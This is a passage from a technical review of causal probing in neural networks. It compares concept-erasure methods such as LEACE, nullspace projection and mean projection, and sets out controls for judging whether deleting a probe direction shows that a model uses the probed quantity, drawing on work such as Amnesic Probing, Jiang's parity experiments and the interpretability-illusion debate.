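where μ is the average hidden state. The matrix W "whitens" the states, which means that it rescales and mixes their numbers until they vary equally in every direction and no longer correlate. Q keeps only the part of the whitened state that correlates with the quantity. W⁺ converts this part back to the original scale, and LEACE then subtracts it.

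For a two-valued quantity, the formula reduces to something more familiar. Let δ be the difference of class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their numbers vary together. If Σ is invertible and u = Σ⁻¹δ, then

h′ = h − δ × [u · (h − μ)] / (u · δ).

The vector u has the same direction as the weights of a probe fitted by least squares. LEACE uses these weights to measure how much of the quantity is in the state, then moves the state along the difference of class means. In the carry example, u points along (1, −1), δ is (2, 0) and μ is (1, 0). Every state without a carry moves by (1, 0) and every state with one moves by (−1, 0), so both groups become (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Both numbers still contain the unrelated amount n, whereas mean projection removed it from the first. Mean projection would therefore disrupt a later layer that reads n from the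 first number, but LEACE would not.

Like mean projection, LEACE needs to remove at most one direction for a two-valued quantity, although it finds that direction in the whitened space. It can also erase a numerical quantity such as a running total, but the guarantee then applies only to probes that minimise squared error. Both methods estimate averages from a sample of hidden states, so an eraser fitted on two-digit sums may leave the carry readable on longer sums.

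### What erasure cost Jiang's networks

The subtitle of Jiang's *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* is too broad for parity. Parity has two values, so deleting one direction, the difference of class means, would have been enough to keep the linear probes from recovering it. Five directions would have been enough for permutations and ten for brackets. Jiang's evidence counts against deleting a probe's weight vector, which is still the usual practice, but not against every single-direction deletion.

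Jiang used nullspace projection to delete up to 100 of the 128 possible directions. On parity and permutations, the networks then lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. Jiang concludes that the networks do most of the task using representations that had seemed unused.

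However, Jiang's refit check showed that many of these erasures were incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, the procedure reached its limit before new probes fell to chance. The LSTM on parity lost 0.97 of its above-chance accuracy even though a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. Jiang refuses to accept this kind of result, where the network fails but the quantity remains readable, as evidence of necessity after a single-direction deletion.

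The clearest results come from Mamba-2, the newer of the two Mamba designs. On permutations, deleting an average of 77 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.184, where guessing gives 0.167, and the network lost 98% of its above-chance accuracy. On parity, deleting 66 directions reduced the new probe's accuracy to 0.517, and the network lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy.

The results for brackets are harder to interpret because the procedure always reached its limit, and deleting 100 random directions from a 128-number state was enough to cause a loss of between 0.31 and 0.64. With only 32 directions deleted, the transformer lost 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions, while the LSTM lost 0.57, compared with 0.28.

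Jiang also ran this test on the fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Their hidden states have 768 numbers, and Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions. On parity, Pythia lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were deleted. Jiang did 16 erasures, one for each of four training runs per model on parity and on brackets, but only 4 of them brought new probes down to chance. Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss a complete erasure would cause, which is correct only if the deleted directions contained nothing else the models needed.

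Deleting 23 directions from one of the small Mamba networks reduced a new probe for parity to 0.514, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Jiang found no other case among the small networks in which a complete erasure had no effect. The network still needed parity, since parity was the answer it was giving. The deletion was in the last layer, and the output layer that follows is a linear readout, so something must have made parity readable again, perhaps the rescaling that usually comes just before the output layer.

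### Collateral damage

Deleting dozens of directions to remove one quantity is likely to remove other information as well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured this in BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They erased three grammatical properties: a word's role in the sentence, its detailed part of speech and its broad part of speech. After erasure with each of the three methods, new probes scored close to or below the score from always guessing the most common label.

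Nullspace projection damaged the hidden states much more than mean projection or LEACE did. For the word's role, which has 41 possible values, it used 779 directions, while the other two methods used 41 each. The hidden states originally varied along 739 independent directions, of which nullspace projection removed 629, mean projection 12 and LEACE 31. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also compared each state before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.31 after nullspace projection, 0.83 after mean projection and 0.92 after LEACE.

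They then gave the true labels back to the altered states, which should restore word prediction if the drop came only from the missing property. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. After nullspace projection, it also returned to about 97% for the broad part of speech, which has only 12 values, but it reached only 87% for the word's role and 92% for the detailed part of speech. In those two cases, nullspace projection had destroyed something the labels couldn't replace, though deleting equally many random directions did even more harm.

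The choice of method can also change where a model appears to use a quantity. In *LEACE*'s experiments on BERT, removing part of speech with nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, while removing it with LEACE did the most at layer 11. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17, but after nullspace projection new probes could still do better than always guessing the most common label.

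Even two methods with the same guarantee can give different estimates of an effect's size. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, fitting each layer's eraser to states that the earlier erasers had already changed. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method, which also equalises the class means but does not account for correlations between the numbers in the state, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 bits for a predictor based only on how common each token is. A researcher who used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on part of speech.

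### Erasing the answer itself

In all three of Jiang's tasks, the probed quantity was the label that the network had to output. On parity and permutations, Jiang also deleted it in the last layer of nearly every small network. Failure was almost guaranteed there. For parity, the output layer gives one score to "odd" and another to "even" and chooses the higher. If the weight vectors for these scores are r₁ and r₂, the choice depends on

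(r₁ − r₂) · h + constant,

which has the same form as a linear probe. If no linear probe can separate the odd states from the even ones, the output layer can't either, leaving aside the effect of any final rescaling. The large losses on these two tasks therefore show little more than that the output layer needs the answer in order to report it.

The same formula gives another reason to doubt that deleting one direction is always too weak. Deleting r₁ − r₂ would make the output layer give the same answer every time, again ignoring rescaling. When deleting the probe's direction barely reduced a network's performance, the output layer must have relied mainly on some other direction.

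The objection is weaker for brackets, because Jiang deleted the count in one of the first three layers and later layers still had to process the altered state. But none of those deletions removed the count completely. An arithmetic experiment can avoid the problem by deleting a quantity that the model doesn't output, such as the carry in 47 + 38, several layers before the model writes the tens digit.

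Erasing the answer doesn't always make a model fail. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used nullspace projection to try to erase the correct judgement from the hidden state that feeds the final classifier. In three versions of RoBERTa, probe accuracy for the judgement fell by between 15 and 37 points. One version's own accuracy fell by 16.5 points, from 80.2%. A second lost only 1.6 points, and the third, which started at only 57%, did not get worse. In two BERT models, the deletion hardly changed the probe's accuracy, so their unchanged answers are not evidence about the effect of erasure.

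The version that lost 1.6 points was still right 78% of the time. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final classifier as linear, which would make it a successful linear probe itself. Either the classifier was not purely linear or the new probes missed information it could use. They suspect that the erasure method removed too few dimensions from a highly redundant state. Erasing the answer just before the output is therefore a better test of the erasure method than of the model's reasoning.

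### A drop when the new probe still succeeds

Jiang's rejection of single-direction ablation goes too far in another respect. Even if a new probe still finds the quantity after the deletion, a drop in the model's accuracy can show that the model uses the deleted direction, though not that it needs the quantity. For example, if the state is (y, y) and deleting the first number makes the model fail, the model must have been using that number, even though the second still holds y.

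Jiang's controls support this weaker conclusion for the networks that tracked brackets. Jiang deleted random directions along which the states varied about as much as along the probe's, to check whether deleting any such direction would do the same damage. Across 32 comparisons, these deletions removed at most 0.004 of above-chance accuracy. The larger losses on brackets were therefore specific to the probe's direction.

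If deleting the probe's direction makes the model perform worse, that is evidence that later layers use something stored along that direction, which may or may not be the bracket count. The drop also doesn't show that the model would have failed if the count had been missing from that direction but available to later layers in another form.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A failed refit check shows that linear probes can no longer read the quantity, but most of a neural network isn't linear. Haghighatkhah and colleagues trained a small non-linear network on their word vectors after erasure, and it could still tell male from female words. Its accuracy was 81.6% after mean projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of nullspace projection, even though the extra rounds changed the vectors more.

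In arithmetic, the operands are an obvious source of such leftovers. Suppose a layer stores three numbers for a sum, recording whether the first units digit, the second units digit and the total are odd (1) or even (−1). For 47 + 38, the state is (1, −1, 1). LEACE would delete the third number, because it is the only one whose average differs between odd and even totals. No linear probe trained on the other two could do better than giving every sum the same score. But the total is odd exactly when one units digit is odd and the other is even, and a later layer could compute this with a simple non-linear step. The model might then answer correctly even though the erasure passed its refit check.

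A non-linear probe trained after the deletion would detect this. Jiang trained non-linear probes at the layers where the quantity was easy to read, and they beat the linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points. But that comparison used unaltered states, where the linear probes were already almost perfect, so it couldn't show what remained after the deletion.

No known method removes every non-linear trace while leaving the rest of the state intact. Both Jiang and *LEACE* cite attempts that made a quantity unreadable to one type of non-linear probe, but another type could still recover it. *LEACE* conjectures that the general problem is intractable unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a hidden state could contain the quantity in encrypted form.

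## When does a fall in accuracy show that the model used the direction?

Deleting a direction may reduce accuracy even if the model doesn't use the probed quantity, because the deletion can damage the hidden state in general. To check for this, researchers make other changes to the same hidden state and compare how much accuracy falls.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the practice of erasing what a probe finds and then testing the model on its own task. The study used nullspace projection to erase six grammatical properties from BERT's last hidden state and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it, which it did 94% of the time.

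As one control, they deleted the same number of random directions. As another, they restored the erased property by attaching its true label to the altered state and retraining the output layer to use it.

| Erased property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | BERT's accuracy after deletion | After random deletion | After giving the label back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word's role in the sentence | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
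| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The broad part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use. Deleting it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, even though always guessing the most common label would be right only 59% of the time, but deleting them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in an earlier layer.

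Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage (a rank correlation of 0.085). Six cases are too few to establish much, because even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. More worryingly, ranking the properties in the table by the number of deleted directions gives exactly the same order as ranking them by damage. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance, because the deletions differ so much in size.

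The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence. In a second version of the experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words from their context. After the broad part of speech was deleted, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after. A model that no longer has the part of speech should make this kind of mistake. The equivalent for 47 + 38 would be an answer of 75, which leaves out only the carry.

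### Harm from any deletion of the same size

BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little. When the property tested was the word's role, deleting random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%. Deleting the directions the probe found reduced it to 7.1%, and the difference is weak evidence that BERT used the role.

The result of the comparison can change with the number of directions deleted. In the original experiment, nullspace projection deleted 585 directions for the detailed part of speech, and deleting random directions did much less harm. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, nullspace projection deleted 765 directions and BERT's accuracy fell to 14.6%, but deleting 765 random directions reduced it to 4.9%.

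Removing the broad part of speech still lowered BERT's accuracy in the repeated experiment, but by less than the original 32 points. Accuracy fell by 21 points with nullspace projection, about 7 with mean projection and about 4 with LEACE. The last two methods deleted only 12 directions each, and deleting 12 random directions had almost no effect. BERT's last step therefore seems to use the part of speech, but the original figure greatly overstated how much accuracy depends on it.

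Researchers need to run the random control on the same task as the deletion, because one task can be far more sensitive than another to the same loss. When Jiang deleted 256 random directions from the fine-tuned Pythia-160M, its accuracy on parity hardly changed, but on brackets it lost 0.418 of its above-chance accuracy. Researchers also need many random draws. If deleting the probe's direction lowers accuracy more than deleting any of 99 random directions, an arbitrary direction would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of doing the same.

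Deleting a random direction may do no harm because it has no effect on the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked for this in an 80-layer language model whose responses sometimes broke down. Deleting a fitted direction at every layer reduced these failures from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 responses and from 23 to 5 in another. Deleting a random direction left 19 failures in the first set and 23 in the second, but it changed the wording of 42 responses in the first set and 44 in the second. The random deletion therefore changed the model's output but had little effect on the number of failures.

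### Directions that carry more variance

A random control with the right number of directions can still be far too weak. Take a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, and a digit probe with nine independent directions. The variances along any 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to the total variance of the states. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so on average it carries 1/4,096 of the total, and nine of them carry

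9 ÷ 4,096 = 0.22%.

Suppose the probe subspace carries 5% of the variance, about 23 times as much as the random subspace. In mean ablation, the average squared length of the change to the state equals the variance along the deleted directions, so deleting the probe subspace moves the state about 4.8 times as far (the square root of 23) as deleting the random one. The random control would need about 205 directions to remove the same variance.

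Real gaps are often this large. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured the variance along a learned direction in five sets of hidden states. The learned direction carried between 1.63% and 4.82% of the total, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, and in every set it carried more than any of 500 random directions. Most of Jiang's probe directions carried tens of times as much variance as a random direction.

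The remedy is to choose control directions that carry as much variance as the probe's. Researchers can build them from the principal components of the hidden states, which are perpendicular directions ordered by variance. The states' values along different components don't correlate, so variances combine simply. If the component p₁ carries 10% of the variance and p₂ carries almost none, the direction

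√0.4 × p₁ + √0.6 × p₂

carries 0.4 × 10% = 4%. Mixing other components in other proportions gives as many such directions as needed. Jiang's variance-matched controls, which did almost no damage, were within 20% of the probe's variance.

Deleting the top principal components is a stricter comparison, because no other nine directions can carry more variance than the top nine components. If deleting the probe subspace lowers accuracy more than deleting these components, the amount of variance removed can't be the reason. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because the top components may contain the probed quantity or something every prediction depends on, such as information that the next token should be a digit. One way to address this is to remove the probe subspace from the saved states before computing the components.

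*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization* also fitted a direction to shuffled labels and deleted it. This control direction comes from the same fitting procedure as the real one, so deleting it would reveal any tendency of the procedure to choose influential directions. The deletion hardly affected the original predictions, but those came from a probe. To support a claim that the model uses the real direction, the same comparison would have to be made on the model's own answers.

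When researchers move a state instead of deleting part of it, they can directly match the length of the control movements to the original. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts on which a language model failed and moved the hidden state halfway towards the state from the unaltered prompt. This corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random movements of the same length corrected 2.78%, and random movements perpendicular to the original one corrected 1.56%. The paper points out that any other movement of the same length still leaves the state further from the unaltered one.

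### Other information deleted along with the quantity

None of these controls detects the loss of a property that correlates with the probed one. If two properties usually occur together, a probe for one may partly rely on the other, in which case deleting the probe's direction removes some of both. To detect such losses, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true labels of the probed property after the deletion.

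The recovered accuracy needs its own baseline, because the label and the retraining help even when nothing has been deleted. Elazar and colleagues tried both without any deletion, and accuracy rose by three to four points. After the deletion of the broad part of speech, giving the label back brought BERT to 97.3%, above its original 94.1%. A full recovery would therefore reach about 97% or 98%, so the 73.8% for the word's role is further from a full recovery than a comparison with 94.1% suggests.

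Restoring the true label can also hide the loss of other information. In the version with hidden words, BERT's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 66.5% after the deletion and the return of the broad part of speech. The label gave BERT information it had often failed to work out from the context, which could have made up for other losses as well. A similar problem arises in arithmetic. The tens digit of 47 + 38 depends on the units digits only through the carry. If a deletion removed both units digits, restoring the carry would still repair the tens digit, and only errors in the units digit of the answer would reveal the extra loss.

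### Damage to general ability

Tests on other tasks can detect losses that nobody thought to probe for. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used them on attention heads, and the same method works for probe directions. Quirke gave three models of seven to eight billion parameters questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, and some factual questions. To score a head, Quirke measured how much deleting it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on one kind of question, then subtracted the largest drop on any other kind. This is stricter than subtracting the average drop, which could be small even if deleting the head badly harmed one task.

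In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, deleting five heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 on clock times, which divides its probability by about 6.5. On every other kind of question, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486, which divides the probability by about 1.6. Across the three models and six kinds of question, Quirke found a cleanly selective group of heads in 13 of 18 cases. In two more, the deletion damaged the target task but also did wider harm. The other three failed the test.

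Factual questions alone are a poor comparison, because a model that can no longer represent digits can still name the capital of France. Almost any deletion that harms arithmetic would therefore look selective. If the direction is thought to represent a carry, better comparisons are additions that don't need one, or questions that ask the model to copy or compare the same numbers.

Even selective damage doesn't show what a component contributes. Quirke found that deleting a group of heads did specific damage, that probes could read task information from the selected heads, and that restoring the state of one head in the group repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then took that head's state from a question that added times and inserted it into one that subtracted them. This raised the log-probability of the first question's answer by 1.209, as expected if the head carried the instruction to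 add. But a state from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338, so the head was evidently carrying something broader about the prompt.

### Deletions that leave a wrong value

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tried to measure directly how well a deletion works. They studied how BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The deletion should remove the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and preserve that of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). They examined the altered states with separate probes, trained on other sentences in which the two numbers varied independently.

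Their score for completeness measures how uncertain these probes become about the subject. For a deletion, it is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". The score is 1 when the probe is undecided and 0 when it is certain. Their score for selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other noun, divided by the largest change possible. If the probability of "plural" for "keys" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78.

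| Method, at BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection (deletes the number) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE (deletes the number) | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep (switches the number) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Three non-linear methods (switch the number) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |

Nullspace projection deletes the state's component along the probe directions, while AlterRep uses the same directions to push the state to the opposite value. Canby and colleagues conclude that deletion is much less reliable than replacing one value with another. The non-linear methods did best in earlier layers, and no method was reliable at every layer.

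Deletion could have removed the information despite its low completeness score. A score of 0.33 means that the probes still gave one value an average probability of about 0.83, but it may have been the wrong value. Canby and colleagues trained these probes on unaltered states and didn't retrain them after the deletion. If such a probe confidently predicted "singular" for every altered state, completeness would be close to 0 even though nobody could tell from the state which subjects were plural. The refit check would show that the information was gone.

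Canby and colleagues' explanation is roughly that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so deleting grammatical number produces a hidden state with no natural counterpart, and a probe trained on natural states can respond to it unpredictably. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but compared only methods that replace a value rather than delete it.

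Like these probes, the later layers of a model learned from unaltered states, so they may treat a deleted carry as a carry of 0. Of the 100 pairs of units digits, the 45 that produce a carry would then give a tens digit that is one too low, and the other 55 would still be right. The model would be making one consistent mistake, although its 55% accuracy would look like guessing. Scoring sums with and without a carry separately would reveal the mistake. This would be good evidence of use, since the later layers must be reading the direction to make it.

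Scattered errors, such as answers of 31 or 902, are more ambiguous, because the altered state may be too unusual for the model to process. This explanation is more likely if zero ablation is the only kind that lowers accuracy.

Canby and colleagues also found that methods with higher scores generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero. The comparison inherently favours replacement over deletion, because a perfect switch from singular to plural should make BERT choose the wrong verb every time, while a perfect deletion should leave it guessing between two forms, with an accuracy of about 50%.

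### A pathway that is normally dormant

An intervention can also work through a part of the network that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y. Its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The third number passes the input on to the output. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

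The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. Patching along v from the input 5 into the input 1 changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same output as for the input 5. v appears to carry the input only because the patch used the variation in the first number to make the second nonzero.

Zero ablation along v is just as misleading here. It turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. The network fails completely, although the third number is still x and still reaches the output. A random control wouldn't reveal the problem, because the damage is specific to v.

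Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. They searched one layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, for a direction that encodes which name came first. The MLP has 3,072 internal numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its internal dimensions can't affect anything later. Patching the best direction they found cut the correct name's logit lead by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching it cut the lead by only 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 numbers made the lead slightly larger.

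In the residual stream after the same layer, patching along the best direction reversed the lead, even without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads couldn't read. Patching the whole state had a similar effect. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because everything the earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. This is reassuring for most probe experiments in arithmetic, which use the residual stream.

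They also tested an operation close to zero ablation, which subtracts a direction without fixing its length at one. In the larger GPT-2 XL, this operation could make the model give a false answer to a factual prompt. The effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that this geometry is common but reject the word "illusion". They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to a direction in the small network that both sides regard as genuine, (0, 0, 1). Removing the direction's disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject a direction that the network uses.

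That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did, would make the loss greater. In this example, rescaling restores the full effect. The patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. But removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction v and rescaling the rest gives the same vector, so v passes the test too. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output.

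The small network is a poor guide for another reason, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. With different axes, its output can be written as x − x + x. The direction v contributes the first x, a perpendicular direction cancels it, and the third number contributes the last x. One could then say that the network does use v. A similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's internal numbers with the residual stream, which they find implausible.

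Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in logits still matters, because three components with a similar effect could together change the answer. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues don't expect it to work for any other pair.

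The two groups nevertheless agree about where the information is. Wu and colleagues' search found a direction in the residual stream that changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases, while the best direction in the MLP did so in only 4%. Replacing the whole component is therefore a useful comparison for anyone who deletes a direction inside an MLP or attention head. If changing one direction does much more damage than replacing the whole component, the model probably doesn't normally rely on that direction.

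Makelov and colleagues found their directions by searching for the greatest effect on the output, which favours this kind of combination. Training a probe tends to put little weight on a number that hardly varies. But if the probe was trained on standardised states, converting its weights back to the original scale inflates the weights on such numbers, so a probe's direction can also be this kind of combination.

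### Choosing the problems and the layer

Testing only the problems that the model first answered correctly makes any ablation that changes its answers look harmful. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 sums right, and deleting an irrelevant direction makes 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Accuracy over all the sums stays at 80%. Over the 800 selected sums, it falls from 100% to 95%, because the sums that the model first got wrong, where it could have improved, are left out.

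*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* shows the reverse effect. Its experiment used only prompts on which the model had failed, so random movements could only raise accuracy, and they "corrected" 2.78% of the failures. A random control on the same selected problems shows how much of an effect comes from the selection. Reporting accuracy on the full set of problems avoids this selection effect.

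Picking the layer with the largest drop also exaggerates the effect. If deletion did nothing at any of a model's 28 layers, but each measured drop had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the largest drop would average about two points. To correct for this, researchers can choose the layer on one set of problems and measure the drop on another. They can also pick the layer with the largest drop for the random control.

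When several layers tie for the highest probe accuracy, as in Jiang's bracket networks, the "best" layer can differ between training runs. Averaging over the runs then mixes results from different layers, and the resulting spread looks like a difference between networks. Choosing the layer by a rule fixed in advance, as Jiang does, prevents this.

The direction can also reflect chance features of the sample used to fit it. To check for this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted a direction on each half of its data. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for a random direction, and deleting either one sharply reduced the failures.

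## If accuracy does not fall, is the representation unused?

Suppose a probe reads the carry in 47 + 38 at layer 10, researchers delete the direction the probe reads, and the model still answers 85. The model may not use the carry at that layer, but there are at least five other explanations, and each needs a different follow-up experiment.

| Why accuracy might not fall | Experiment that would show it |
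|---|---|
| The test was too small to detect a drop | Use more problems, choose ones whose answer depends on the quantity, and measure the logit difference |
| The deletion did not erase the quantity | Train a new probe on the altered states (the refit check) |
| Other tokens or layers still supply the quantity | Delete it at every token and across a band of layers |
| Later layers compensate | Patch in a wrong value, and repeat the deletion in later layers |
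| The model reads a different direction | Delete the difference of class means, or patch along it |
| The model does not use the quantity | All of the above find nothing, although the same method lowers accuracy for a quantity the model certainly uses |

An ablation method that never lowers accuracy, whatever it deletes, can't show that a carry is unused. One way to check the method is to delete the units digits at the tokens where the question states them, since no model can add 47 and 38 without those digits.

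### Tests that are too small

If a deletion spoils a share d of the model's right answers, a test of N such answers has a (1 − d)^N chance of showing no change. This chance is about 5% when d is 11% and N is 25, or when d is 1% and N is 300. Seeing no drop on 25 such answers therefore does not rule out a loss of about one in nine.

A large test can also miss the effect if few of its problems depend on the quantity. In long addition, the carry into a column changes the carry out of it only when the column's two digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs. If a deletion broke only this link, the carry out would be wrong in at most a tenth of randomly chosen columns. Testing only sums like 57 + 48, whose tens digits add up to 9, could make these errors up to ten times as frequent.

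### Copies at other tokens and layers

The refit check covers only the layer and token where researchers delete the quantity. The quantity may still reach the answer from elsewhere, even if no probe can find it in the altered state.

Huang and Chang's image-counting network produces its answer from the final state of a summary token. A probe could read the count from this token in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the token's state there didn't change the answer, while replacing it in the final layers did. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers the network was still adding information from the other tokens to the summary token. If so, deleting the count from the summary token in those layers would also have had little effect, because later layers would have supplied the count again.

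A single token may also have only part of the influence on the answer. When Huang and Chang copied the state of one object from an image with three objects into an image with one, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. Deleting the quantity at every token and in several consecutive layers, as Armstrong did, addresses both problems, but it needs a control that makes random deletions at the same tokens and layers.

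### Later layers that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* found that when one layer's output is missing, a later layer can make up for the loss. It illustrates this with a small network that has an input u and a component x, which normally equals u. The output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f is the contribution of a later layer. Two versions of f keep the output unchanged when researchers set x to 0. In self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and otherwise f is u. In the other version, f is always −x, so the later layer cancels whatever x contributes. The paper calls this "erasure", but cancellation is a clearer name here.

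Deletion can't distinguish the two, but patching can. Suppose u is 3 and the donor's value is −3:

| | Normal output | Output with x deleted | Output with x patched to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | −3 + 3 = 0 |
| Cancellation | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −3 + 3 = 0 |

With self-repair, the normal output comes entirely from x, so the network uses x even though it does not need it. The patch shows this by changing the output from 3 to 0. With cancellation, x has no net effect on the output, so neither deleting nor patching x changes it. *The Hydra Effect* reports that these simple networks are surprisingly good models of what happens in real language models.

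*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that models of various sizes compensate for the loss of single attention heads on ordinary text. This repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Some of it came from the final rescaling of the hidden state. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 logits and the deleted part supplied 1 of them. If the deletion also reduces the hidden state's length from 10 to 9, rescaling multiplies the remaining lead of 4 by 10/9, so the lead falls by only about 0.6. Because repair is usually incomplete, the logit difference may fall even when accuracy doesn't.

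Those experiments deleted the output of a single component. Deleting a direction from the residual stream instead removes everything that earlier layers have written along it, so a later layer has to read the quantity from elsewhere or recompute it. For 47 + 38, a layer after the deletion could recompute the carry from the stored 7 and 8. Deleting the carry's direction in the later layers too would prevent this, if those layers write the carry along the same direction. If accuracy falls only then, the later layers were probably restoring the carry.

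### A model that reads a different direction

A probe's weights may cancel unrelated variation that the model itself tolerates. Suppose a layer stores a signal z, which is 4 with a carry and −4 without one, mixed with an unrelated number n, which is −1, 0 or 1. The layer also stores n separately:

h = (z + n, n).

The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly z. Its direction is (1, −1)/√2, and deleting it gives

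h′ = (z + n, n) − (z/2) × (1, −1) = (z/2 + n, z/2 + n).

Suppose the later layers read only the first number and treat a positive value as a carry. The deletion changes this number from z + n to z/2 + n, which halves the signal. But 2 + n is still always positive and −2 + n always negative, so accuracy stays at 100%. A researcher who measured only accuracy might conclude that the model doesn't use z, although every answer depends on it.

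With more noise, accuracy would fall, but by too little to show the model's full reliance on z. If n is normal with a standard deviation of 2, accuracy drops from 97.7% to 84.1%. Deleting the direction (1, 0), which the model reads, would reduce it to 50%. The class means differ along this same direction, so deleting the difference between them would reveal the full reliance. Refitting a probe after the first deletion would also give a warning, because the new probe could still read z/2 + n.

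### Counting the days between two dates

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, draw a much stronger conclusion from a null result. They asked language models questions such as how many days are between March 15th and June 22nd. Their probe predicted the sine and cosine of the day of the year, which place the 365 days around a circle. In the second of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, the probe accounted for 98% of the variation in these values.

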